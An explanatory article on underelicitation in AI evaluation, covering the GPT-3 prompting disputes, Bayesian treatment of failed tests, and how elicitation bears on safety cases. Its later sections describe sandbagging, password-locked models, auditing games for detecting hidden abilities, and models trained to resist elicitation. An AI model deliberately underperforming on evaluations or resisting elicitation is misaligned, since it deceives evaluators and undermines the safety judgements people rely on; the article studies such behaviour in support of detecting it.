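# Underelicitation as an objection to evidence of AI failure and of AI safety

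## What elicitation is and how the objection is used in both directions

Elicitation is everything testers do to a trained AI model to bring out its best performance on a task. Underelicitation is doing too little of this, or using the wrong method, so that the result understates what the model can do. Researchers who look for dangerous abilities worry about underelicitation because a weak test can make a capable model look harmless. People who think well of AI raise the same worry when a study reports that a model did badly at something useful.

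Suppose a team gives a model fifty short computer programs, each containing one security flaw, and asks it to find the flaws, using one short question per program. The model finds four. A company that had hoped to automate its code reviews concludes that AI can't do the job well. The model's developer, who had feared that criminals would use it to break into computers, concludes that AI doesn't pose that danger. A critic points out that the model could not run the programs, saw no solved examples and had one try at each, and argues that with more help it might have found forty. If the critic is right, neither conclusion follows.

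### Ways of bringing out an ability

The British government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, describes elicitation as a range of ways to improve a model's performance after training, from careful prompts to outside tools. Changing the prompt takes the least effort. In the imagined test, the team could tell the model to go through each program line by line and list every place where outside data enters. It could also put three solved programs before the new one, which is called few-shot prompting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) groups worked examples with "prefill", in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Worked examples and prefill both change only the model's input, not its parameters, the numbers set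 during training.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. With one, the model could run each program, read the error message and try again. Testers can also allow more attempts or more computing time, such as by giving the model twenty tries at each program and counting a success if any of them finds the flaw. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests that gave models larger budgets of text to work in and let them resubmit answers repeatedly. The tests used a single simple scaffold, and the paper treats the results as a conservative lower bound because a scaffold built for the task can substantially change the same model's score on the same benchmark.

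Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's parameters. The team trains the model on a few hundred solved programs before testing it on new ones. Testers also read the transcripts to see how often the model failed for a spurious reason, such as a broken tool, and fix the cause. The checklist *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* includes this step.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made an early attempt to measure the gains from elicitation. It built a series of agents on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and tested how much modest extra effort improved performance on moderately easy tasks. Its example protocol adds a safety margin to test results because the developer might improve the model before the next round of tests, or outsiders might do so after stealing its parameters.

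A capability is what a model can do under some stated amount of elicitation, as opposed to what it usually does. The same model could find four flaws when asked one bare question about each program, and forty when given tools and twenty tries. Over-elicitation is obtaining a result through help, pressure or contrivance that would not be present in the situation the claim is about. An example is telling the model that every program contains exactly one flaw, which a working reviewer would not know.

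A low score can also result from sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, either because someone trained or told it to or as its own strategy. Researchers study sandbagging by instructing a model to underperform or by "password-locking" it, which means training it to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a certain string. A locked model can also serve as a positive control, a case where the ability is known to be present, so researchers can check whether their methods detect it. If a team's methods cannot unlock an ability that the team knows is there, their failure to find an ability in a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

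### The GPT-3 dispute

The objection took its familiar form in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received. In July, Kevin Lacker published a test in which GPT-3 answered factual questions well but answered absurd ones just as readily. It said the sun has one eye and explained how to "sporgle a morgle". Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the prompt had to establish what the speaker GPT-3 was imitating could do. He added two examples and an instruction to answer nonsense with "yo be real", and the model began to reject such questions.

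Arram Sabeti tried this fix on a larger set of questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. With a longer prompt, GPT-3 classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones correctly. Early on, it classified a sensible question about how a hard drive works as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, and the error went away when he added two sensible ones. Other errors remained. The prompt included a nonsense example about rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 classified a sensible question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows as nonsense too.

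In a post the same month on writing fiction with GPT-3, Sabeti argued that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known version of this point, that sampling (drawing answers from a model) can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. One good answer shows that some prompt works, unless the answer was luck, but no finite number of bad answers can rule out the possibility that another prompt would work.

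The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that wording may matter so much because GPT-3 was trained to predict how a text continues, mistakes included. A weak answer might therefore be an accurate prediction of what a weak writer would have written next. nost considered fine-tuning a better test because it gives the model a direct signal of what the tester wants. nost also warned enthusiasts that once a person has tuned the prompt by hand, the score reflects both the person's contribution and the model's, and that a comparison between models is biased unless each has had the same amount of tuning.

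The best-known sceptical reply was *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. In one of their examples, someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis anticipated the response that a different prompt would have worked, and they printed one that did. The new prompt said that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered two answers. GPT-3 picked the safe one, which it would have done half the time by guessing. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will give the right answer. This is a strong point about usefulness, because a user who must already know the answer to recognise a good prompt gains nothing from the model, but it is weaker as evidence that GPT-3 lacked the ability.

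Both sides selected their evidence. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled well. Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the published failures on a newer GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus replied in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that retesting only old failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They reran 80 prompts and counted 40 successes, or 50 percent,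 compared with 45 percent in 2020. GPT-3 now gave a wrong answer to a sum about frogs on a log that it had got right in 2020.

Davis also tested the prompt fix himself. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a 2022 post on the web forum LessWrong, had revived "yo be real" in reply to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had published GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions in *The Economist*. Davis (2022) suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added "I don't know" as a third permitted answer, supplied three examples, and published every question he ran. GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable. It said it did not know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and it got five of the seven questions it did answer right.

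Other readers of the LessWrong post also reran the prompt, with mixed results that depended partly on the sampling settings. One of them raised an early and good objection of over-elicitation, arguing that the fix made the task easier by announcing that nonsense was coming. The commenter roughly estimated the chance that a question is nonsense at 1 in 10,000 without the announcement and about 1 in 3 with it. By Bayes' rule, reaching 80 percent confidence from 1 in 10,000 takes evidence about 40,000 times more likely if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. From 1 in 3, it takes a factor of 8, which simple cues, such as words that rarely occur together, might provide.

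These models are now outdated. A later comment under the same post reports that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without any special prompt.

### The premise that both arguments need

The objection now does its work in two settings. One is the reply to a failure study, meaning a study whose headline result is that an AI system performs badly at a useful task. Written out, the defence runs:

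1. The study infers from a model's failure that the model cannot do the task.
2. The inference is sound only if the test used enough effort to bring out the ability, had it been there.
3. The test did not use enough effort.
4. So the study does not show that the model cannot do the task.

The other setting is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), safety cases for the most advanced models rest more and more on tests of what a model cannot do. The part that depends on such tests is the inability argument:

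1. The model failed at the harmful task when testers tried to make it succeed.
2. The test used enough effort to bring out the ability, had it been there.
3. So the model cannot do the harmful task, even if someone tries to make it.
4. So releasing the model does not create this particular danger.

The failed test may be a set of questions, a trial that finds no uplift, or a round of red-teaming that finds nothing. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system behaves harmfully or its safeguards fail.

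Both arguments depend on whether the test used enough effort to elicit the ability. Researchers who report a failure assume that it did, their critics deny it, and anyone who argues that a model is safe because it lacks an ability has to assert it. How likely a test is to miss an ability is a question for evidence, and the answer does not depend on who would welcome the result.

How much elicitation is enough can depend on the claim, though. A company deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how well it will work for its own staff in ordinary use. If a study claims only that a model fails in such use, showing that experts with a custom scaffold did better doesn't refute it. A claim about danger has to allow for the most capable person who might misuse the model, and if that person can check the answers, one success in twenty tries may be enough. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability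 Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI as requiring elicitation that minimises underelicitation and fits both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method in which developers test with stand-ins at least as dangerous as the people and models they do not trust. This standard is hard to meet. Once a model's parameters are public, the stand-ins would have to match the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving.

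Successful tests draw complaints as well, usually of over-elicitation.

| | Claim about usefulness | Claim about danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The model failed** | Claim: AI is no good at this. Complaint: underelicitation; a competent user would have got more out of it. | Claim: AI is not dangerous at this. Complaint: underelicitation; a determined attacker would try harder. |
| **The model succeeded** | Claim: AI can do this work. Complaint: over-elicitation; ordinary users do not have hand-tuned prompts or the best of many tries. | Claim: AI is dangerous at this. Complaint: over-elicitation; the testers contrived a situation that would not arise. |

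### The charge of a double standard

Anyone who reads along the top row of the table may suspect that AI's defenders demand every possible effort before they accept a failure study, yet accept a developer's finding of no dangerous capability on much less. Critics can be accused of the reverse, taking failure on one bare prompt as proof of incompetence while calling a developer's reassuring result underelicited. The remedy in either case would be to apply the same rule for what a failed test shows, whichever conclusion the failure supports. Official language sometimes does this already. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", which applies the same caution to both columns of the table.

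Showing a double standard requires evidence that one person or organisation judged two failed tests of comparable effort differently, when the purposes of the tests did not justify the difference. A person who discounts both failure studies and inability arguments is consistent, as is a person who accepts both. The two arguments also often come from different people. Sabeti and Branwen were defending GPT-3 against claims that it lacked understanding, whereas METR and the AI Security Institute raise underelicitation because they fear missing a danger. A contrast between a forum post and a company's safety report shows only that two authors disagree.

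## What a failed test shows, and how people judge unwelcome results

Branwen's point about GPT-3 was that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. This applies beyond prompts, because another tool or training method might also succeed where the testers failed. Writers on dangerous capabilities now treat this asymmetry as basic. *Limitations*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, lists it first among the challenges of AI evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound.

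A success can still mislead, since a model may have guessed the right answer from four options or memorised a published solution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore holds that neither a single success nor a single failure shows whether a model has a capacity. This conflicts less with Barnett and Thiergart than it seems to, because they mean the particular thing the model did, such as exploiting a security flaw, and a working exploit is dangerous however the model produced it. But showing that the model can find flaws in unfamiliar code takes more than one success.

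People make a worse mistake when they conclude that failures show nothing, just because failures cannot prove that an ability is absent.

### How far a failure should lower confidence

Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. The model then fails a test that it would pass with probability s if it had the ability and would always fail if it didn't.

In 200 such cases, 100 models would have the ability and 100 would not. If s, the chance that a model with the ability passes, is 0.9, then 90 of the able models pass and 10 fail, and all 100 of the others fail. Of the 110 failures, 10 come from models with the ability, so the probability that this model has it is 9 percent. If s is 0.3, 70 able models fail as well as the 100 others, and the probability is 70 in 170, or 41 percent. In general, the probability is (1−s)/(2−s). It doesn't depend on what the reader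 would like to be true, so a failure on a test with s = 0.9 leaves a probability of 9 percent whether the ability is spotting tumours or writing malware.

In these terms, a complaint of underelicitation is a claim that s was low. Even if s was zero, the reader only returns to the starting figure of 50 percent and never goes above it, so a critic who shows that a test was weak has not shown that the model has the ability. This applies equally to someone defending a product against a failure study and someone attacking a developer's inability argument.

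Readers may also start from different places. With a starting probability p, the probability after a failure is p(1−s)/(1−ps).

| Chance that the test reveals the ability if present (s) | Reader who began at 10% | Reader who began at 50% | Reader who began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Two honest people can therefore look at the same failed test and disagree widely about the model. They should agree on which direction the result moves their views, though, and if they agree on s, they should also agree that the result multiplies the odds by 1−s.

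Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited the best the model can do. In the example, this means that s is unknown, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't make s zero. A reader who thinks 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely should use the average, 0.6, and lower the estimated probability that the model has the ability from 50 percent to 29 percent. Researchers can narrow the range for s by running their methods on models in which they have planted an ability, as in the positive controls described earlier.

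Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions fail independently. Seven independent failures at s = 0.3 would lower the odds slightly more than one failure at s = 0.9. But a model that failed because it had no way of running the programs will fail again for the same reason. Suppose there is one chance in five that the testers' method could not bring out the ability even if the model has it. Then a reader who began by giving the model a 50 percent chance of having the ability can never get below about 17 percent, however many times the testers repeat the method, and only a different method could lower the figure further.

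### Rare successes and the rule of three

Many models succeed at a task only some of the time, so whether a test records any success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, a user who tries once will almost certainly see it fail and conclude that it is hopeless. Ten independent attempts will all fail about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), and 100 will include at least one success about 63 percent of the time.

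A single user can be right that a model is of little use for a task even if it succeeds once in 100 attempts, because that user has to read and judge every answer. An attacker whose script automatically checks whether a break-in worked loses only computing time on the failures, unless they also raise an alarm. The same applies to harmless work such as programming, when the programmer has a good set of automatic checks.

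The 63 percent figure also assumes that the model has a 1 percent chance of success on every attempt at the task. A model would also average 1 percent on a benchmark if it always solved one problem in a hundred and never solved the other 99, and more attempts at those 99 wouldn't help. The average score from one run doesn't show which case applies, but testers can find out by repeating individual problems.

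When a model fails every attempt in a test, a simple formula gives the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1−p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1−p is close to −p, so the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 1 percent after 300 failures and about 3 percent after 100. For ten failures, the rule gives 30 percent and the exact calculation gives 26 percent, so a ten-attempt test with no successes can't rule out, at the 95 percent level, that the model succeeds one time in four.

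The rule covers only further attempts on tasks drawn from the same pool, with the same prompt, tools and settings. A more skilled user or attacker changes p, so the rule does not cover their attempts. If 300 attempts with one prompt all fail, the success rate with that prompt is probably below 1 percent. But those attempts don't measure the rate with a better prompt or a custom scaffold, and neither would another thousand with the old prompt. The difference can be large. CeSIA cites research in which seemingly trivial changes to the format of worked examples moved a model's score by as much as 76 percentage points.

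The tasks raise the same difficulty. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on others from that set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. For misuse, they want evaluators to be better than attackers at finding what a model can do, a standard close to Redwood Research's. As long as the model's parameters stay secret, evaluators might meet it with advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is even harder for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

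### What counts as having a capability

All these figures depend on a shared understanding of what counts as the model having the ability. But people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model "can" do a task, because they allow it different amounts of help.

Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance in linguistics offers one way to decide which help is fair. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to comparisons between humans and machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas one who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it.

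To tell the two kinds of failure apart, researchers remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed infants puppet shows in which objects rested on a surface or floated, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones. The same procedure can confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence than the failure to talk, because using sign language removed the most obvious alternative explanation and so raised s, as defined above.

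On Firestone's view, then, testers may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, but may not supply the ability itself. The puppet show, for example, removes the infant's need to hold anything but doesn't teach the infant about gravity.

Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. It defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. In one of its examples, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also measured directly which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. The direct measure often gave better results, which suggests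 that some models could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences but had trouble answering questions about them.

Unequal help can also distort a comparison between people and models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, "anthropofabulation", in which people score a machine against an inflated picture of what humans can do.

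A model can also fail a test because it has too little computing time. Geiping and colleagues built a model that refines its internal state over a variable number of steps before it answers. Given a sentence about making lamps, it failed with few steps to work out that the glow sticks were too big, rather than the jars. With more steps and the same parameters, it got the answer right.

It can be hard to decide which obstacles are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues reported that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards this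 reply. They count a failure as auxiliary if its cause lies in parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds, and in many cases only a study of the model's internal workings could establish that. Until someone does such a study, the claim that the failure was auxiliary is a hypothesis. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't help a user whose work involves both analogy and counting.

Millière and Rathkopf also observe that researchers on language models almost always apply the distinction in one direction, to argue that good performance need not show competence, which they see as a sign of bias. The observation may be true of research on machine cognition, but it doesn't hold for tests of dangerous capabilities, where METR and others have designed protocols to address the worry that poor performance conceals an ability.

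Another tradition defines ability conditionally: people can do whatever they would do if they tried. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) applies a short version of this definition to AI, on which a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. The paper distinguishes capability from propensity, which is what the model tends to do. For example, a model might be able to guide someone towards a biological weapon and still decline.

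Philosophers have worked out a fuller version for language models, in which a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold. Failures under other sets of conditions do not count against the model. Requiring reliability rules out lucky guesses. A model counts as "trying" if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, which assumes nothing about inner experience.

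Testers can vary the input to check whether a model tried to solve the problem. Suppose a model correctly reports that a program has a flaw on line 12, but the prompt contained a hint mentioning line 12. The testers move the flaw to line 30 and leave the hint alone. If the model still answers line 12, it was repeating the hint. Testers can also reword the question without changing the program. If the answer changes, it is suspect too. The same kind of check can expose memorised benchmark answers.

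This account allows any prompt or tool, provided the model is still doing the task. A case reported by CeSIA shows how far this departs from Firestone's rule. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the company's Gemini model a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, as part of its input. Gemini could then translate a sentence from Kalamang into English. Under Firestone's rule, the books supplied the missing knowledge, just as a course in Mandarin would. The conditional account treats them as a background condition and concludes that Gemini can translate Kalamang, which is the answer that matters to a linguist who has the books.

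The account also explains why a refusal is poor evidence of inability. A chatbot that declines to write malware has not tried to write it, and a model that is sandbagging has not tried either. Safety training mostly changes how often a model tries, and a different prompt or a little fine-tuning can often reverse that change. Strictly, fine-tuning makes a new model, but if the model succeeds after very little of it, the original probably had the ability already.

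A model may be able to do things in general that it cannot do in a particular setting, where some conditions are fixed. Someone using a chatbot through a website can change the prompt and little else. If an outside filter blocks all malware before it reaches the user, the product cannot provide malware, although the model inside it can still write some. Testers studying a product's failures therefore need to vary only the conditions its users can change, but testers arguing that a model lacks an ability need to vary every condition if its parameters might leak. The conditional account gives no rule for when to stop searching. Under it, a model has an ability if some set of conditions produces the behavior, so one success is enough to show the ability, but testers who find no such set still have to judge how thoroughly they looked.

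### How people judge studies they dislike

Estimating s and deciding what counts as fair help leave so much room for judgment that a reader's preferences can easily determine the conclusion. Psychologists have studied how this happens, mostly with political questions.

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the classic experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding. The students read each study's result, then its method, some criticisms and the replies to them, and rated the study on a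 scale from −8 to 8.

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). Average ratings of how well the researchers had done each study were as follows.

| Readers | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, supporters of the death penalty (24) | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 1979, opponents (24) | −2.1 | −0.3 |
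| Repeat, supporters (50) | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| Repeat, opponents (68) | −0.56 | 2.25 |

Each group had a higher opinion of the study that agreed with it. One criticism in Guess and Coppock's materials was that a different ten pairs of states might have given the opposite result. A reader can raise that objection against either finding, much as anyone can respond to a failed test by saying that a better prompt might have worked.

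The better-known conclusion of the 1979 experiment has held up less well. The students said that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views, by 1.5 points among supporters and 1.7 among opponents. But every student saw both studies, so the experiment had no control group, and it relied on people's own reports of how their opinions had changed. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao reported in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that polarisation after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. When Guess and Coppock later randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence, so people can judge an unwelcome study harshly and still learn from it.

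Some harshness is even reasonable. If the model fails the earlier test, whose s was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, a reader who was 90 percent sure the model had the ability should now think it 79 percent likely that the test was the weak one (s = 0.3). A reader who began at 10 percent should think it 52 percent likely. They judge the test differently even though both applied the same rule to the same result. It would be a mistake to use the surprise twice, by first deciding from the result that the test was weak and then ignoring the result because the test was weak. The correct calculation lowers the first reader's confidence in the ability from 90 percent to 78, whereas discarding the result would leave it at 90.

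Much of the bias seems to lie in which results people choose to scrutinise. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith's *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. The flaws they found could all have been real, just as a critic who lists six ways in which a failure study underelicited a model may be right about all six. The bias would show only in the welcome studies that the critic never examined. Either camp may have this bias. In 51 experiments, people judged nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics, and liberals and conservatives favoured the version that suited them to a similar degree.

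The phrase "isolated demand for rigor" comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), which imagines a "Science Czar" judging research on the minimum wage. When shown a study favourable to minimum wages, the Czar asks for a stricter level of statistical significance, then a randomised trial, then proof that nobody has hidden unfavourable results. Each request is sensible. Then someone brings a statistically insignificant trend from six restaurants in Ohio suggesting that minimum wages do harm, and the Czar declares the question closed. The double standard described earlier would be an isolated demand for rigor in either direction.

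Alexander objects to selective demands for rigor. He has no quarrel with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who in his telling finds nearly everything insufficiently rigorous. Someone who demands exhaustive elicitation for every failed test may be just as impractical, but is not making an isolated demand. Whether higher stakes could justify holding one test to a stricter standard than another is a separate question.

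Telling people to be fair is a weak remedy for bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, they told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. In both experiments, so did materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

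Much the same question applies to model tests. A reader inclined to dismiss ten failed attempts at a useful task can ask whether ten successes under the same conditions would have seemed convincing. The reader can then imagine that the ten failures were at a dangerous task, and ask whether the test still seems too weak.

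## How well elicitation methods recover abilities known to be there

Researchers can't calculate s, the chance that a test reveals an ability the model has, from a failed test alone, but they can estimate it with password-locked models, which are trained to hide an ability unless given a password. They check which elicitation methods bring back the ability without the password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary tester would see. A method that recovers only half the difference between these scores has missed some of the model's ability.

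### Recovery by training and by prompting

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained open models with about seven billion parameters, from the DeepSeek and Mistral families, on good answers when the password was present and on a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The training also included decoys, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the models would not respond to just any odd sentence.

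The four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the bug in a program, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Fine-tuning on correct answers recovered nearly all of the hidden ability on three of them. On tasks with long answers, one correct answer was often enough for most of the gain, but the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

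The exception was explaining mistakes, where scores stayed well below the true level however many reference explanations the researchers used, probably because the model could not imitate them well. The gap closed when the researchers trained it on answers from the model it had learned to copy. A tester without those answers would have mistaken the lower score for the model's limit.

Poor demonstrations caused a similar shortfall. Models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but often performed far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem would matter most for an ability beyond any human's, since nobody could write good demonstrations of it.

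If testers cannot produce good answers but can recognise them, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes, provided the locked model's first answers were good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward because it imitated a very weak model.

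Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build locks that resist clever prompts, so their models were a poor test of prompting. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) added a second kind of locked model that was harder to unlock. It compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model and steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it in the harder kind. A tester who relied on prompts for code because they had worked on multiple-choice questions would therefore have missed the hidden ability in the harder kind.

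### Telling a hidden ability from an absent one

In those experiments the researchers knew which models they had locked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld that knowledge from a team of testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the AI Security Institute. The testers received five models, two of which a rival team had locked. The rival team had also given some of the unlocked models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

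The testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly judged all three unlocked models to be locked. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

One of the wrongly accused models was a copy of a small Llama model, padded with extra parameters that added no ability. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they became suspicious when it kept repeating failed commands. Anyone who expects a model to be capable can likewise mistake ordinary incompetence for a sign that something is holding the model back.

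Prompting also misled them, because many prompts raised the scores of unlocked models as much as those of locked ones. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Some of the most effective prompts had nothing to do with the task.

Training on a single correct transcript recovered the hidden ability in both locked models, although the testers ran out of time to try it on one of them and the researchers confirmed that result afterwards. It also raised some scores that nobody had suppressed: one unlocked model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and a standard small Llama model gained 10 on reasoning problems. These gains are direct evidence that an ordinary test can understate a model's ability even when nothing is hidden. They support the objection that a score is ten points too low, but not the claim that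 a model which failed almost everything would have passed.

The same training also produced clear cases of over-elicitation. Most models learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could win by repeating the demonstration. On a set of hacking exercises, one locked model gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from the password, so at least some of the extra gain must have come from something other than removing the lock.

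Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than detecting it, because training corrects a low score whether sandbagging or a poor test caused it. For now, they recommend training on examples of the task itself. Training on other tasks recovered the abilities of only one of the two models, and training the models not to refuse requests recovered neither model's abilities.

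Other researchers have looked for methods that need less training or none. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that small random changes to a model's parameters raised the scores of underperforming models. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this, the best scores rose by an average of 9 percent on tasks with a hidden ability and 4 percent on the others. The results overlapped too much to distinguish the two kinds of task.

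*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) used a method from clinical tests for feigned impairment. Someone who knows nothing gets about half of two-option questions right, so a score far below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Small models told to underperform did not score that low, so a score near chance cannot rule out a hidden ability.

Methods that work on a model's internal signals have had more success. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* matched fine-tuning with only about 40 pairs of honest and underperforming answers, though it reached its limit on the harder kind of lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) tested a related approach on 48 versions of three small models, using multiple-choice science questions. Recovery was similar on a second set of questions.

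These methods usually start from examples of the model answering honestly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* points out that a tester who could get such examples by supplying the password would not need to elicit anything. The paper instead uses prefilled answers, which recover part of the ability without training. Training can also fail. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) produced models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning.

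### Sorting failures without a known answer

Testers of a new model have no password to check against, so they have to judge from its failures. METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures into three types and treat each differently.

| Type of failure | Description | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Has little to do with ability, and one fix works for nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
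| Real | Has no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off | Is easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its allowance of text | Either fix it, or try to fix it beforehand and count what remains as failure |

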